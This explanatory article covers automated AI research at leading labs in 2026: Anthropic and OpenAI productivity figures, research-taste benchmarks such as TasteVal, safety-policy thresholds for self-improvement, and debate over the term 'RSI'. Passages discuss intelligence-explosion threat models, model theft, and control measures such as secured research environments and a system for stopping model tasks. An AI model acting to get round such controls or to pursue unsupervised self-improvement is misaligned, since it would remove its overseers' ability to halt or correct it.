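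A laboratory could therefore have a system that met the definition of ASARA and still not get an explosion. It might also be unable to tell whether an explosion was coming. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the entire future course of the returns and generation times, so Ord warns that returns above 1 this year would be some evidence of an explosion but couldn't confirm one.

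## Automated AI research in company laboratories

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were using their models to do much of the work of building the next ones, so a seed AGI was no longer necessarily hypothetical. Whether one exists depends partly on what counts as the system. One LessWrong commenter thought that all of Anthropic might be a "seed AI equivalent", but only if its researchers were included, and doubted that improvement would continue if people retreated into supporting roles. The commenter thought the models mainly lacked "research taste", the judgement researchers use to decide which problems and experiments are worth the effort.

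### Model, agents or company

A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. It becomes a group of agents that can carry out experiments when it has chips to run on, a program that lets it write and execute code, and copies of itself to share the work. A company adds people, who choose the goals, pay for the chips and throw out bad results.

If a laboratory's staff went away for a year and left the agents running on the same chips, the results would help show whether the agents were a seed by themselves. They would be if they trained a better model and that model trained a still better one in less time. If the models improved for two months and then stalled because the agents had been optimising the wrong thing, any seed would have to include the staff.

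AI companies were building better AI every year before AI could help them, so steady improvement isn't enough to make a company a seed. Now AI helps with the research, and it is improving too. Anthropic's researchers are about as clever as they were in 2023, but the models they work with get much better every few months. The company would be a seed if the models did so much of the work that each gain led to a bigger one. That could happen with people still involved, as Burtsev's ratio allows.

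The boundary matters for security. If a group of agents is enough, a thief who copies the model and has plenty of chips could start an intelligence explosion elsewhere. If the process also needs the company's staff, code and records of old experiments, the stolen model is much less useful. The boundary also affects how to stop the process. On August 7, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly fell.

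### Anthropic: who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

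Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now merges 800. If Claude uses two lines where the engineer would have used one, the real increase is fourfold. If half of the remaining code is for tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the most important work has only doubled. More programming also isn't the same as more research progress. Changing a single line can fix a failing training run, and a month of excellent programming may add nothing to the next model if the experiment tests a bad idea.

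Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording excludes the extra tools, but respondents had to guess how much they would have produced without AI, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

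Anthropic's experiments are better evidence about research, though people set the goals. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't show that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

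In another, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

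Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. If nine out of ten of a researcher's choices are strong, a model with these success rates would improve on about a quarter of all the researcher's choices. Letting the model take over would still be risky, because it would often replace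 a good choice with a worse one. The judge may also have been too generous to the models, given Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output.

Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most, and that people still do this. It replies that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is good at this kind of work, so progress could speed up a great deal even if Claude never develops taste in choosing problems. This is a good argument for expecting faster progress, but it doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating, because the work left to people would still limit the pace. Anthropic's engineers already produce code faster than people can review it.

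### OpenAI: how much the agents work

OpenAI found that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, up from less than one hour before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. That had risen to $2,400 by October, according to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

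These figures measure effort, and an agent may spend eight hours building a whole experiment or retrying a command that doesn't work. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had many more chips by then, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them.

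| Task length for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded by themselves at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

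OpenAI nevertheless said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition doesn't include a required success rate. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This fits the view that people still choose the direction. However, the measure understates planning because it counts tokens, the pieces of words that models write, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than a program.

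In a survey reported in the November update, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as useful. That is far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, although the companies asked different questions. The researchers would rather lose the agents than half of their colleagues, so by this measure the agents are also well short of Cotra's parity, at which losing the machines would hurt more than losing *all* the people. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are guesses, and the researchers may have been reluctant to imagine their colleagues leaving.

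### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

None of these figures separates research taste from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to do this in *TasteVal* for one part of taste, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models, and allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The person or model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result.

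Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the models were compared with the best attempt. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. At that rate, it would take a little over 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert all 40 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's true advantage could be slight or very large. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

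Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mostly by reaching good results sooner. That is valuable when chips are scarce, because doubling efficiency is like doubling the chips' speed. It is less useful if the next advance requires a result that nobody has reached with any amount of computing.

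Each task also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could have been chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The models were also worse than the experts at distinguishing real improvements from luck. The experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

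Jaffe and Sherburn then used an AI with web access to look for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned an existing method or combined several, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained no inventions either, as 20 percent tuned an existing method, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified one. The lack of inventions is more likely due to the setting than to an inability of models to invent, because 40 hours on one chip, with a fixed score to raise, gives little opportunity to invent anything.

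The contest's largest omission is that it didn't test the choice of problem, since every contestant was given one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing AI agents' research proposals with the papers people went on to publish. A proposal that matches no later paper isn't necessarily bad, because researchers may have missed a good idea. But in a blinded study, experts judged such proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also lacked a match. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their papers describe completed work, and many bad ideas are abandoned before that point.

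*rTaste* (2026) asks models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper, and treats this as a different ability from proposing new research. Compared with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra more often went beyond the paper and set stricter tests for its experiments, which passed them less often. It isn't obvious which model has better taste, since a high pass rate may come from choosing easy experiments.

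Nobody has shown that a model or group of agents in late 2026 could sustain AI progress alone. People still choose the problem and decide which results to trust, though agents are very good at the steps in between. A company, including its staff, is a more plausible seed. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, mostly because of AI, which is evidence that AI already contributes a lot there. But the doubling could be a one-off gain, and a seed needs each speed-up to help produce the next.

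### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

AI companies also have to decide when a model is close enough to starting an intelligence explosion to need special precautions. They do this in their policies by setting thresholds for AI research and self-improvement.

| Company | Threshold | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 |
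| OpenAI | Critical | Be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or cut the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | AI research and development | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| Google DeepMind | Automation of machine learning research | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI models, at about the same cost |

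OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's comes from the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that, to meet its threshold, AI has to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since experiments and chips also limit the pace.

The policies define their thresholds in both of the ways that writers define AGI. OpenAI's High threshold compares the AI with an engineer, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a research team. Anthropic's depends instead on the rate of progress. Anthropic's previous policy, from 2025, had a threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the assessment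 was more subjective than it would like.

A threshold for the rate of progress is harder to dispute, but it can be confirmed only after much of the progress has happened. OpenAI's test for Critical requires a fivefold speedup to last several months. If that means three, the company will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it can be sure. OpenAI acknowledges the delay by calling this a "lagging indicator". Its "leading indicator", the superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning but is vaguer. Opus 5.5 already outperforms leading experts at designing experiments on small tasks, but the definition doesn't specify how many of a scientist's other skills a model would need.

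In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public with that rating. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the tests, which include finding out why an OpenAI experiment failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, reducing the time needed to train a small language model and improving a trained model within a fixed budget. Each of these gives the model a goal, as TasteVal does. That is reasonable for High, since an engineer's assistant doesn't normally choose the research programme, but high scores on such tests wouldn't show that a model was near Critical. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

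A High rating requires stronger security, while a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Before letting its staff use Astra more widely, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Anthropic's policy is less strict. At its automated research threshold, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic may already be close to that threshold. This is uncertain because METR may be using a different comparison period, and AI caused most but not all of the doubling.

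### From "AGI" to "RSI"

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) became a popular phrase in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that it "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published its figures in June. OpenAI then said it saw early signs of RSI in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. When OpenAI published its own figures in September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI" and that its post didn't spell out the abbreviation.

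The change probably came about partly because "AGI" had become hard to use without starting an argument about whether it had already arrived. "RSI" refers directly to a process that a company can try to track in its own records and that many people worry about. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear RSI could set off an intelligence explosion. Using the term may also be good for business. The management professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, along with a lot of sincere belief, and the analyst Michael Spencer noted that the latest very large investments in AI startups had gone to those working on RSI.

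But the new term, "recursive self-improvement", is about as ambiguous as the old one. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and says that nobody has built one. OpenAI's November update defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", which has been going on for years. OpenAI's safety policy, however, equates it with fully automated AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect the largest effects from full automation, but also apply the term to AI that creates or selects training data for later models.

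| What people may mean by RSI | State of affairs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps people develop better AI | Routine |
| AI produces training data for its successors | Also in use, as in Constitutional AI |
| AI does most of the research while people choose the direction | Partly true at the leading companies |
| AI develops its successor without people | Has not happened |

As with "AGI", readers can go wrong by combining claims that use different definitions of "RSI". Someone who reads that OpenAI has observed RSI, and elsewhere that RSI leads to an intelligence explosion, may conclude that an explosion has begun. But the first claim is about AI that helps people do AI research, while the second is usually about AI that can do the research without them.

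The ambiguity could soon matter in law, because OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. Every large AI company would have something to report immediately under OpenAI's broad definition. But a company using Anthropic's strict definition could automate nearly all of its research and truthfully report no recursive self-improvement, as long as its staff still chose what to work on.
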